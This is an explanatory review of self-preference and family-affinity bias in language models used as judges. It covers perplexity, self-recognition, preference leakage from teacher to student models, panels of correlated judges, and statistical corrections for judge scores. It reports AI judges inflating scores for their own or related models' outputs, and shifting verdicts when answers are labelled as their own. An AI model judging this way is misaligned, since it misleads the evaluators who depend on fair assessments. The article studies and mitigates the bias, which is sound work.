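Suppose a model assigns the three tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their log-probabilities are −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08, which average −1.39, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

A model mostly writes tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. Text from models with similar training should also be fairly predictable to it. If judges give higher marks to text that is more predictable to them, they could favour themselves, their model families and other similar models without identifying the author.

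This explanation comes from *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024). The study used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two models. It sorted the pairs of responses by their difference in perplexity and checked how often the judges and the human voters preferred each response. Five of the six judges clearly favoured the response with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people. Among pairs with the same difference in perplexity, whether a judge had written one of the responses made little difference for most judges.

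Wataoka and colleagues left GPT-4, the judge with the strongest apparent self-preference, out of the analysis because they couldn't obtain its perplexities. The evidence that GPT-4 was biased is also weaker than it looks. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other response. The researchers take the difference, 0.52, as the size of the bias.

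An unbiased judge could produce almost the same figures. Suppose GPT-4's response really was better in 94% of pairs, the human voters chose the worse response 8% of the time, and GPT-4 as judge did so 5% of the time, independently of the voters. More than half of the votes against GPT-4's response would then be mistakes, and a fair judge should disagree with them. GPT-4 would agree with 94.5% of the votes for its own response and 43% of the votes against it.

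Later studies find that predictability doesn't fully explain judges' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined a judge that compared answers in different languages. The judge's preferences correlated at only −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log-perplexity, and it still favoured English over Chinese when that difference was held constant.

The rubric study compared nine open-weight judges' own answers with other models' answers in the most predictable quarter of the texts. In programming, the judges were 1.48 times as likely to pass their own failed answers as other models' failed answers. They were only 1.03 times as likely to do so in medical conversations, and no more likely in a test of following instructions. This comparison is rough, because a judge's own answers may still be the most predictable ones within that quarter.

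### What adding likelihood to the regression can show

Awuni and colleagues extended the analysis from a judge's own text to text from its model family. In an experiment with four families, they recorded each judge's average log-probability for the first 400 characters of every answer. The average was −0.69 for answers from the judge's family and −1.38 for answers from other families, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4.

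Adding the difference in log-probability between the two competing answers to the regression reduced the coefficient for sharing a family from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%. Sharing a family with the judge then raised a candidate's odds of support by about 12%, down from about 35%, and the effect was still statistically significant.

This doesn't mean that familiar wording causes 61% of family preference. Suppose training taught a judge and the other models in its family to begin answers with a caveat, and also taught the judge to favour answers with caveats. Its family's answers would be more predictable to the judge, which would also score them higher for their caveats. Adding log-probability to the regression would then shrink the family coefficient, even if predictability had no effect on the verdicts. In that case, changing a few words to make an answer less predictable, while keeping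 the caveat, would not change its score.

Predictable text may also be better text. If clear writing is easier for a judge to predict, and the judge scores it higher because it is clear, then the log-probability the judge assigns partly measures quality.

Adding any useful predictor to this kind of regression can shift the family coefficient, as adding the human verdicts did, so the drop doesn't measure the share of the effect that predictability explains. But such shifts are usually upward, so they are unlikely to have caused the drop. The log-probabilities also cover only the start of each answer, so if the rest matters, the regression may have removed too little of the effect of predictability.

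### Recognition

A judge must be able to recognise its own text to favour it for that reason. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, GPT-4 told its own news summaries from those of people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and both exceeded 90% accuracy after 500 training examples. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly.

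The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove recognition causes the preference. Both tasks involved choosing between two summaries, so a model that had learned to pick its own in one task might do the same in the other. Self-preference in the original models is also in doubt, because Roytburg and colleagues' baseline reversed it for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on these summaries.

The rubric study asked judges whether they had written each answer. On programming tasks, when the nine open-weight judges correctly claimed a failed program as their own, they were 1.88 times as likely to pass it as they were to pass another model's failed program. When they didn't claim it, they were 0.72 times as likely. This is consistent with judges favouring programs they recognise as their own, but a judge might also claim a program because the code looks convincing.

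A more direct test is to change what the judge is told about the author. The 2024 study did this by swapping the labels on pairs of summaries. On one of its two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary falsely labelled as their own. The swap had no clear effect on the other dataset or with Llama 2.

Chae, Kim and colleagues ran a larger version with ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). They asked every model to choose 20 story ideas from the same 200, each one sentence long, to remove differences in writing style. The models then rated one another's choices from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

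In the main experiment, each judge scored its own and other models' choices under both true and false labels, which read either "your own selection" or "another language model". The same choices scored 0.43 points higher on average when labelled as the judge's own. Compared with their scores for unlabelled choices, six of the ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores, GPT-5.5 only lowered them, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered them under both labels, but less under the "own" label.

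The true author made a difference of only 0.02 points. The design made a small difference likely, because Chae and colleagues had paired each judge's own choices with others that the same judge had scored about equally without labels.

They repeated the experiment with research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall marks by 0.20 points and novelty marks by 0.24, but lowered feasibility marks by 0.12, so a judge doesn't simply give a bonus to anything labelled as its own.

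Labels influence judges, but most evaluations don't provide them. Without labels, the judges in the story experiment showed no self-preference on average, after the researchers controlled for quality and strictness and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between the choices. But individual judges differed widely. In an analysis of all ten judges that let self-preference vary between judges, its standard deviation was 0.41 to 0.63 points. Some judges may therefore have favoured or penalised their own choices by as much as the label effect.

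Chae and colleagues also see the lack of self-preference as evidence against familiarity, because each model had a recognisable pattern of choices and should have found its own choices the most familiar. This is evidence against a preference for familiar ideas, but it hardly tests a preference for familiar wording. Every choice used sentences from the same list, which the researchers shuffled before judging, so the wording of one model's choices should be about as predictable as another's. We would therefore expect little or no bias even if judges did prefer familiar wording.

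### Shared training data

Developers often train a model, the *student*, on text written by another model. If that other model or a closely related model later acts as judge, it may favour the student. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage* by training their own students.

Three *teachers* (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) each wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained one copy of Mistral 7B on each set of responses, then did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B, producing six *students*. They started from versions without instruction training, so that text from other models would be less likely to affect the results. Students built from the same model differed only in which teacher's responses they learned from. The teachers then compared the students' answers to two standard sets of open-ended prompts.

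The *preference leakage score* measures how much higher each teacher rates its own student than the other teacher does. For each student, it takes the win rate given by the student's own teacher, subtracts the average of the two teachers' win rates for that student, and divides by that average. The final score is the mean of the two students' results. Suppose each teacher gives its own student 60% of wins and the other teacher's student 40%. Each student's average win rate is 50%, so the score is (60 − 50)/50 = 20%. When the students are evenly matched, the score equals the gap in percentage points between the two teachers' win rates for the same student.

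| Teachers | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large in the first two rows and absent in the third. One possible reason is that GPT-4o and Llama write more alike, so their students' answers differ less and the two judges have less basis for preferring different ones.

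This is the strongest causal evidence for any of the four explanations, because the researchers controlled the students' training. It also avoids much of the difficulty with quality, since both teachers judged the same answers. But the teachers may have different standards, and each student may have learned to meet its own teacher's. Human judgments would help show which teacher judged more accurately.

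Li and colleagues also measured the effect with judges that were related to the teachers. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the average score was:

- 23.6% when the teachers themselves judged;
- 19.3% to 22.3% when the students learned from models that had themselves learned from the judges;
- 8.9% when the judges were close relatives of the teachers, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o;
- 2.8% when they were more distant relatives, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

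The last figure may be low partly because the older judges were weaker and less consistent. In separate tests, the score rose with the share of training data that came from the teacher, with no clear threshold below which the bias disappeared.

The score also depended on how students learned. It was only 5.2% for students that learned from the teachers' verdicts on pairs of answers instead of copying the teachers' responses. Copying had a much larger effect, perhaps because it changes a student more, although one might expect judges' preferences to pass most easily through their verdicts.

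The judges could not reliably identify their own students' text. Their accuracy was between 30% and 53%, depending on the judge and the format, which is no better than guessing. A judge therefore doesn't seem to need to recognise its student's text to prefer it. A small classifier trained on the students' answers could tell 82.4% of the time which of the three teachers a student had learned from, so the answers did differ in consistent ways.

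To find out which features of the answers influenced the judges, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers. Each rewrite removed distinctive style, formatting or wording, and was meant to keep the meaning. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge, so the starting scores differ from those above.

| Teachers | Original | Without style | Without format | Without wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
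| GPT and Gemini | 17.5% | 9.0% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama and Gemini | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| GPT and Llama | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 2.4% |

Surface features therefore seem to account for part of the effect, but much of it remains after each change. The test has no control in which the model rewrites the answers without removing any particular feature. Having one model rewrite all the answers would probably make the students' answers more alike, which could by itself reduce the score.

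### Which explanations apply to which tasks

Several of these explanations could apply to the same judge. A student model trained on a judge's text may copy the judge's errors and phrasing, so the judge would be more likely to accept a wrong answer from the student and also to favour its phrasing. If the phrasing is distinctive enough, the judge might misidentify the answer as its own.

Shared mistakes are the most direct explanation for the bias on factual questions, and they can account for bias towards any similar model, including one from another company. Wording could still affect the verdict when the judge isn't sure whether an answer is right. Li and colleagues found the least preference leakage on mathematics and other questions with definite answers, and more on programming and writing.

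A travel post or a story has no correct answer, so shared mistakes can explain only how a judge treats any factual claims in it. Familiar wording could matter more here, and so could shared standards, such as a preference for caveats or bullet points. The evidence doesn't yet separate these two explanations, because training can teach a model both to write in a certain way and to prefer writing like that.

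Recognition explains self-preference better than it explains affinity bias, especially when an evaluation tells the judge who wrote each answer, as can happen when a model reviews and revises its own work. Recognition could cause affinity bias only if the judge mistook other models' text for its own. In the 2024 study, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to identify summaries as their own regardless of who had written them, but that would not explain why a judge favours the models most similar to it.

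### Changing predictability without changing quality

Awuni and colleagues say that a direct test would vary how predictable an answer is to the judge while keeping its quality the same. A researcher could do this by writing several versions of an answer with the same facts, structure and length. Human readers would check that the versions were equally good. The judge would then mark each version in a separate session, without being told who wrote it. If familiar wording matters, the more predictable versions should get higher marks.

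Human readers might miss small differences in quality, so it would help to use two judges from different families and look for pairs of versions where each judge finds a different version more predictable. If one version were better, both judges should tend to prefer it. If familiar wording drives their preferences instead, they should disagree, each preferring the version it finds more predictable.

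The same experiment could also test the other explanations. To limit the role of recognition, the researcher could use only answers from unrelated models and ask the judges afterwards whether they had written them. If every version kept the same conclusion, shared mistakes could not explain any difference in marks. To separate predictability from a preference for a particular style, the researcher could edit the text in several unrelated ways. If judges favour predictable text, their marks should follow the change in log-probability, whichever kind of edit caused it.

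*Perplexity Trap* (2025) ran a close version of this experiment on search models. It had a language model rewrite documents at different *temperatures*, a setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen. Lower temperatures gave more predictable text (lower perplexity) with similar meaning, and human annotators checked its quality. The search models rated the more predictable documents as more relevant. These models score how well a document fits a query, so the result may not apply to judges that assess quality.

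The closest experiment with judges is by Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. They replaced two words with synonyms and looked at reading-comprehension questions where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other answer was right. Mistral Small 24B chose the right answer in 34% of these cases, up from 27%, and Kimi K2 did so in 32%, up from 29%. The judges also became worse at recognising their own text.

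Even after the synonym replacement, both judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. This is consistent with judges favouring answers that share their mistakes, since synonyms leave the error in place. The small improvement could mean that judges favour familiar wording or that they recognise their own text, because replacing words can make a text both less predictable and harder to identify. Measuring each answer's log-probability before and after the replacement would show whether the verdicts changed most where predictability fell most.

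## Choosing judges, combining them and correcting their scores

An evaluator can reduce a judge's bias without knowing its cause. The simplest step is to choose a different judge. Adding judges helps less than an evaluator might expect from their number, and correcting the scores requires people to check some answers from every candidate.

### Choosing one judge

For a fair ranking, a judge should be about equally similar to every candidate, because overrating them all by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. To measure this, the evaluator can give the possible judges and all the candidates the same test, with reference answers and questions hard enough that every model makes mistakes, and calculate CAPA for each pair. Here are the scores of two invented judges with three equally accurate candidates:

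| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Judge Y | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Judge X is less similar to the candidates on average, but Judge Y is the better choice for ranking them. If the judges relied only on their own answers and the models were as accurate as S and T, each 0.1 increase in CAPA would add about 5 points to a candidate's score. Judge X would then score Candidate 3 about 10 points above Candidate 1, and Judge Y would score it 1.5 points above.

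Picking a judge from a different company is a poor substitute for measuring how similar the models are. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) calculated distances between nine models from their responses to shared prompts. Qwen and GPT models were 0.045 to 0.065 apart, about as close as models within one family, while Kimi-K2.5 was at least 0.103 from every other model. These distances are rough because they come from only five prompts.

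Kohli has firmer evidence, from nine judges on 1,000 items. In each of the three pairs with the most strongly correlated errors, the two judges came from different developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). The errors of the two OpenAI models correlated at only 0.44, as did those of the two Meta models.

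The judge should also be more accurate than the candidates, if such a model exists. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a weaker judge can completely reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge marks 100 two-option items against its own answers, 80 of which are right. One candidate is right on the same 80 items and 5 more, and another is right on the same 80 and 15 more. The judge scores the first candidate at 95%, because they agree on those 80 items and on the 15 that both get wrong. It scores the second at only 85%, although the second is right on 95% of the items and the first on 85%.

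A judge that ranks high on a general leaderboard may not rank high on the evaluator's own task. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on several benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth at matching human preferences on MT-bench, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Testing a judge on items like those in the planned evaluation is safer than relying on its leaderboard rank.

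Norman and colleagues also warn that percentage agreement overstates how well judges match people. On MT-bench, the judges agreed with people about 79% to 85% of the time, but their Cohen's kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Most of this gap probably reflects how badly judges handle ties, because the percentages leave out comparisons that people called ties and the kappas seem to include them. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't be the main reason. If the three possible verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement would still give a kappa of 0.78.

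If one model reviews another's verdict, the evaluator should test the two together, because low similarity alone doesn't make a model a good second judge. Wang and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as a false claim that experts favoured one option. Qwen2.5-72B answered first, and a second model read its reasoning before giving the final answer. With the false expert claims, Kimi-K2.5 was 82% accurate alone but only 50% accurate when reviewing Qwen. GPT-4o was the best reviewer for three of the four kinds of cue, even though it was much more similar to Qwen than Kimi was.

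### The effective number of votes

Adding judges helps most when their errors are independent. The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as a panel of correlated judges.

To derive it, record each judge's result on an item as 1 if its verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose there are k judges, each judge's errors have variance v across the items, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is r. The variance of the panel's average error is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

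[k·v + k(k − 1)·r·v]/k² = (v/k) × [1 + (k − 1)·r]

For n independent judges it would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives

effective number of votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)·r)

If r is 0, the panel is worth k votes, and if r is 1, it is worth only one. S and T had a phi of 0.36, so a panel of those two would be worth 2/1.36 = 1.47 votes.

Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges from seven developers:

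9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.13 = 2.18

A hundred judges with the same average correlation would be worth 2.52 votes, and no number of them could exceed 1/0.391 = 2.56.

The judges read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli used their most common answer as the reference. The 95% confidence interval for the effective number of votes was 2.07 to 2.31.

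All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. If judges this accurate made independent errors, all nine would almost never agree on a wrong label.

Kohli repeated the experiment on three other tests. SNLI uses the same task as the first test, MNLI. The task in AlphaNLI is to choose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench it is to choose the better of two chatbot responses.

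| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel barely beat its best member on MNLI and trailed it on the other three datasets. If the nine judges had been independent, a majority vote on MNLI would have been right about 94% of the time. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation among them to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

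### Ambiguous items and a coarse control for difficulty

Some of these shared errors may not be errors. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of these came from that third. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half the people had chosen the reference answer. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer, so the judges often gave the same answer as a large minority of people.

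Ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. RewardBench has definite right answers, but all nine judges tended to favour the first response there. This could contribute to the correlation by making them fail together when the better response came second.

The control for item difficulty is also coarse. Kohli sorted the MNLI items into three groups by human disagreement. This grouping explained 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the 94% expected from independent judges. Using ten groups raised that to 13.5%, so a finer measure might explain more.

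Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models. The study's design favours people in this comparison because it simulated each person's vote by drawing at random from the labels for that item, which removes any tendency for particular people to make the same mistakes.

### When a panel beats its members

The best-known case for panels comes from Verga and colleagues. Kohli reconciles the two studies by saying that the earlier one compared its panel with the average judge. In fact its tables compare the panel with GPT-4 and with each of its three members: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The following figures are Cohen's kappas with human graders on three question-answering tests:

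| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat its best member on two of the three tests and cost less than a seventh as much to run as GPT-4. But its leads over the best member are small and have no confidence intervals. On a ranking of chatbots, the panel's Kendall's tau with human votes was 0.778, against the best member's 0.730. If the ranking covered nine models, as these values suggest, the panel put about one more pair of models in the right order. GPT-4's low score on Natural Questions also depended on the prompt. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725.

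The judges in these question-answering tests had reference answers, but Kohli's judges did not. Reference answers leave less room for shared mistakes about the facts, which may partly explain why the two studies reached different conclusions.

A more recent study of automatic labelling for online shops, *SynthAVE* (2026), found that a panel can outperform every one of its judges even when their errors are strongly correlated. The judges were 21 combinations of models and prompts. Their errors correlated at 0.36 on average, so together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Correlations averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, a much larger difference than Kohli found. Some of the same-family pairs were probably one model with two different prompts, which would raise the within-family average.

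A panel's advantage over its best member also depends on how close the judges are in accuracy. Three independent judges with 80% accuracy reach 89.6% by majority vote. If their accuracies are 90%, 70% and 70% instead, the majority is right only 86.8% of the time, so the best judge would do better alone.

On MNLI, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the average judge 67.5%, so the panel was clearly better than a judge picked at random. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. An evaluator with enough labelled items to identify the best judge for a task should probably use that judge alone, but otherwise a panel is safer.

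### Choosing the panel's members

The choice of judges on a panel can change which candidate wins. Awuni and colleagues started from a panel with one judge from each of their four model families. Replacing it with a panel in which a judge shared a family with one of the candidates changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes (95% confidence interval 16.4% to 20.8%). A Qwen-only panel changed 22.1%, and a Gemma-only panel changed 58.3%. The Gemma figure probably reflects position bias more than favouritism, because the Gemma judge reversed most of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

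The 18.5% isn't all due to favouritism either, because replacing any judge will change some close outcomes. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. Some of the changes may also be from a win to a tie, which matters less than a change of winner.

Awuni and colleagues advise against letting one candidate's family dominate the panel. Including one judge from each candidate's family helps, but the judges' preferences for their own families cancel out only if they are equally strong, and in their experiment the Llama judge showed a weaker preference than the others. Excluding judges from every candidate's family avoids this problem, but the evaluator should still check how similar the remaining judges are to each candidate.

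Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky prove in *RoPoLL* that a single faulty judge can bias the usual way of pooling scores without limit, and they propose a more robust method. On a fixed scale the bias is limited but can still be large. If two judges give an answer 8 out of 10 and a third always gives 1, the average is 5.7 but the median is 8. The median doesn't help when two of the three judges are similar and make the same mistake, because it then ignores the score from the judge that is right.

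### Adding evidence from outside the panel

Checks that don't depend on a language model's opinion can catch errors that the judges share. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) took panels that judged computer code and replaced one judge's vote with the result of running the code's tests. The effective number of votes hardly changed (−0.04, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.10 to 0.02), but accuracy rose by 10 to 23 points on decisions with a one-vote margin. The entire gain came from these close decisions, because replacing one vote can reverse a 5–4 decision but not a 7–2 one. The effective number of votes is an average over all items, so it can hardly change even when an addition to the panel is very useful.

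If all the judges make the same mistake, replacing one vote can't fix it. *JuryProbe* (2026) presents a method that estimates when judges are likely to have missed the same factual error. When that risk is high for an answer they accepted, the method sends the answer to a separate check against evidence, even if the judges agree.

Kohli's figures suggest how to divide a limited number of checks between split and unanimous decisions. The panel made 280 errors on MNLI, and 251 of them were on the 681 items where at least one judge disagreed. Checking a split decision would find an error 37% of the time, compared with 9% for a unanimous one. Most checks should therefore go to split decisions, but some should go to a random sample of unanimous ones, and a check must be able to overrule the whole panel.

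### Correcting a judge's score

People can also check a random sample of answers to estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct its scores. Let a be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and w the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Solving the earlier formula, judge score = accuracy × a + (1 − accuracy) × w, for accuracy gives

corrected accuracy = (judge score − w)/(a − w)

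Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the 100-question example, S accepts 55 of T's 60 right answers and 9 of its 40 wrong ones, so a is 0.917 and w is 0.225. T's judge score is 64%, and the correction restores its true accuracy:

(0.640 − 0.225)/(0.917 − 0.225) = 0.60

The divisor a − w is *Youden's J*, which measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones. A low J makes the correction unstable because it magnifies errors in the judge score. If a judge accepts 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, J is 0.1, and a one-point error in the judge score becomes a ten-point error in the corrected accuracy.

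### Each candidate needs its own correction

It is tempting to estimate a and w once and use them for every candidate, because human labels are expensive. This fails when the judge treats candidates differently. S accepts only 48 of the independent candidate's 60 right answers and about 3 of its 40 wrong ones. Correcting both candidates with the rates for T gives these results:

| Candidate | True accuracy | Judge score | Corrected with T's rates | Corrected with its own rates |
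|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 60% | 64% | 60% | 60% |
| Independent model | 60% | 51% | 41% | 60% |

The shared correction has widened the false gap from 13 points to 19. Estimating the rates from a mixture of both candidates' answers doesn't help, because with the average rates T gets 69% and the independent model gets 51%, still a gap of about 19 points.

A correction shared by all candidates cannot repair a distorted ranking. It subtracts the same number from every judge score and divides by the same J, so the candidates stay in the same order as long as J is positive. The division also widens the gaps between their scores, which makes a wrong ranking look more convincing.

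In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found this failure with real models when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points. The last column uses separate human labels for each candidate, and twice as many labels in total as the shared correction.

| Subject | Judge | True lead | Judge scores | Shared correction | Separate corrections |
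|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.7 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.4 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.2 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.3 |

The shared correction increased the error in every row, and all four of its confidence intervals excluded the true lead. Gemma 4 underrated the other Gemma model much as Mistral Large did, so family preference wasn't the cause. Both judges were poor at telling Gemma 3's right biology answers from its wrong ones, with a J of 0.09 for Mistral Large and 0.18 for Gemma 4.

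Fiedler recommends comparing J between candidates before using the same correction for them. A large difference is a clear warning, but the mathematics results show that a small one doesn't make a shared correction safe. In the example with S, J is nearly equal for T (0.69) and the independent model (0.73) because S accepts more of T's right answers and also more of its wrong ones. Affinity bias may often take this form, so evaluators should compare a and w separately.

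The separate corrections in the table use *prediction-powered inference*. The basic version takes the judge score on all of a candidate's answers and adds the average difference between the true marks and the judge's marks on the labelled ones. If people labelled 100 of T's answers and found the same pattern as before, with S accepting 9 wrong answers and rejecting 5 right ones, the correction would be −4 points, lowering the score from 64% to 60%. The version that Fiedler used also gives the judge less weight when its marks are uninformative.

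Even this method overestimated Gemma's lead in biology. When a judge is this poor, the estimate depends mostly on the labelled answers. Both judges' results came from the same pool of labelled questions, so one unrepresentative sample could explain both errors.

A judge's error rates can also vary within one candidate's answers, for example by subject. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both acceptance rates in its estimate of accuracy and can use different rates for different groups of answers. Each candidate's answers still need labels, because the judge can treat two candidates' answers differently even within the same group.

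### How much human labelling a judge can save

If every candidate needs its own human labels, a judge may seem to save little work. Dorner and colleagues calculate the most it can save. They assume that people label a random sample of a candidate's answers, that the judge marks any number of further answers, and that the final estimate must be unbiased. A judge can then make each human label worth at most

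1/(1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true marks on that candidate's answers.

They prove that this factor can't exceed 2 if the judge's accuracy in marking the candidate's answers is at least 50% but no higher than the candidate's own accuracy. Suppose a candidate gets 90 of 100 items right, and the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers along with 10 right ones. The judge is also 90% accurate, but half of its rejections are mistakes. Here ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. Better prompts or more marks from the judge can't push the factor above 2 unless the judge becomes more accurate than the candidate.

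The actual saving can be far smaller. When S judges T, ρ is 0.71, so 100 human labels are worth about 199. The weaker T marks 66% of S's answers correctly, but it would be nearly useless as a judge of S, because ρ is only 0.20 and 100 labels are worth about 104.

In experiments on MMLU and MT-bench, Dorner and colleagues found factors below 2 in almost every case, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the candidate. The main exception was leading models of the time judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, the judges only compared the candidate's answers with their own, so a judge that reads the candidate's reasoning might do better.

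The limit of 2 doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the candidate, the limit rises to 4. This could happen when the judge has a reference answer or can run a program's tests. But for a new model that may be better than any available judge, the number of human labels needed stays roughly the same.

When questions have definite answers, evaluators can also save labels by reusing an expert's reference answer to mark every candidate's answer to the same question. The expert work then grows with the number of labelled questions, and each new candidate adds only the easier job of comparing its answers with the references.

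### What to report

Fiedler, Norman and colleagues and Awuni and colleagues each end with a checklist for evaluators. Combined with the measurements of similarity, their advice comes to a short list:

- **The judge:** its exact version and prompt, its similarity to each candidate with a confidence interval, and its chance-corrected agreement with people on similar items.
- **Stability:** how often its verdict changes when the two answers swap places or when the same test runs again. Both matter, because Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts in repeated runs while strongly favouring one position.
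- **The panel, if there is one:** the error correlation for each pair of judges, the effective number of votes, each member's accuracy beside the panel's, and any changes in the ranking when one judge is removed.
- **The correction:** the method, the number of human labels for each candidate and how the evaluator sampled them, and the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepted from each candidate.
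- **The result:** scores before and after correction, with a confidence interval for the difference between candidates as well as for each score.
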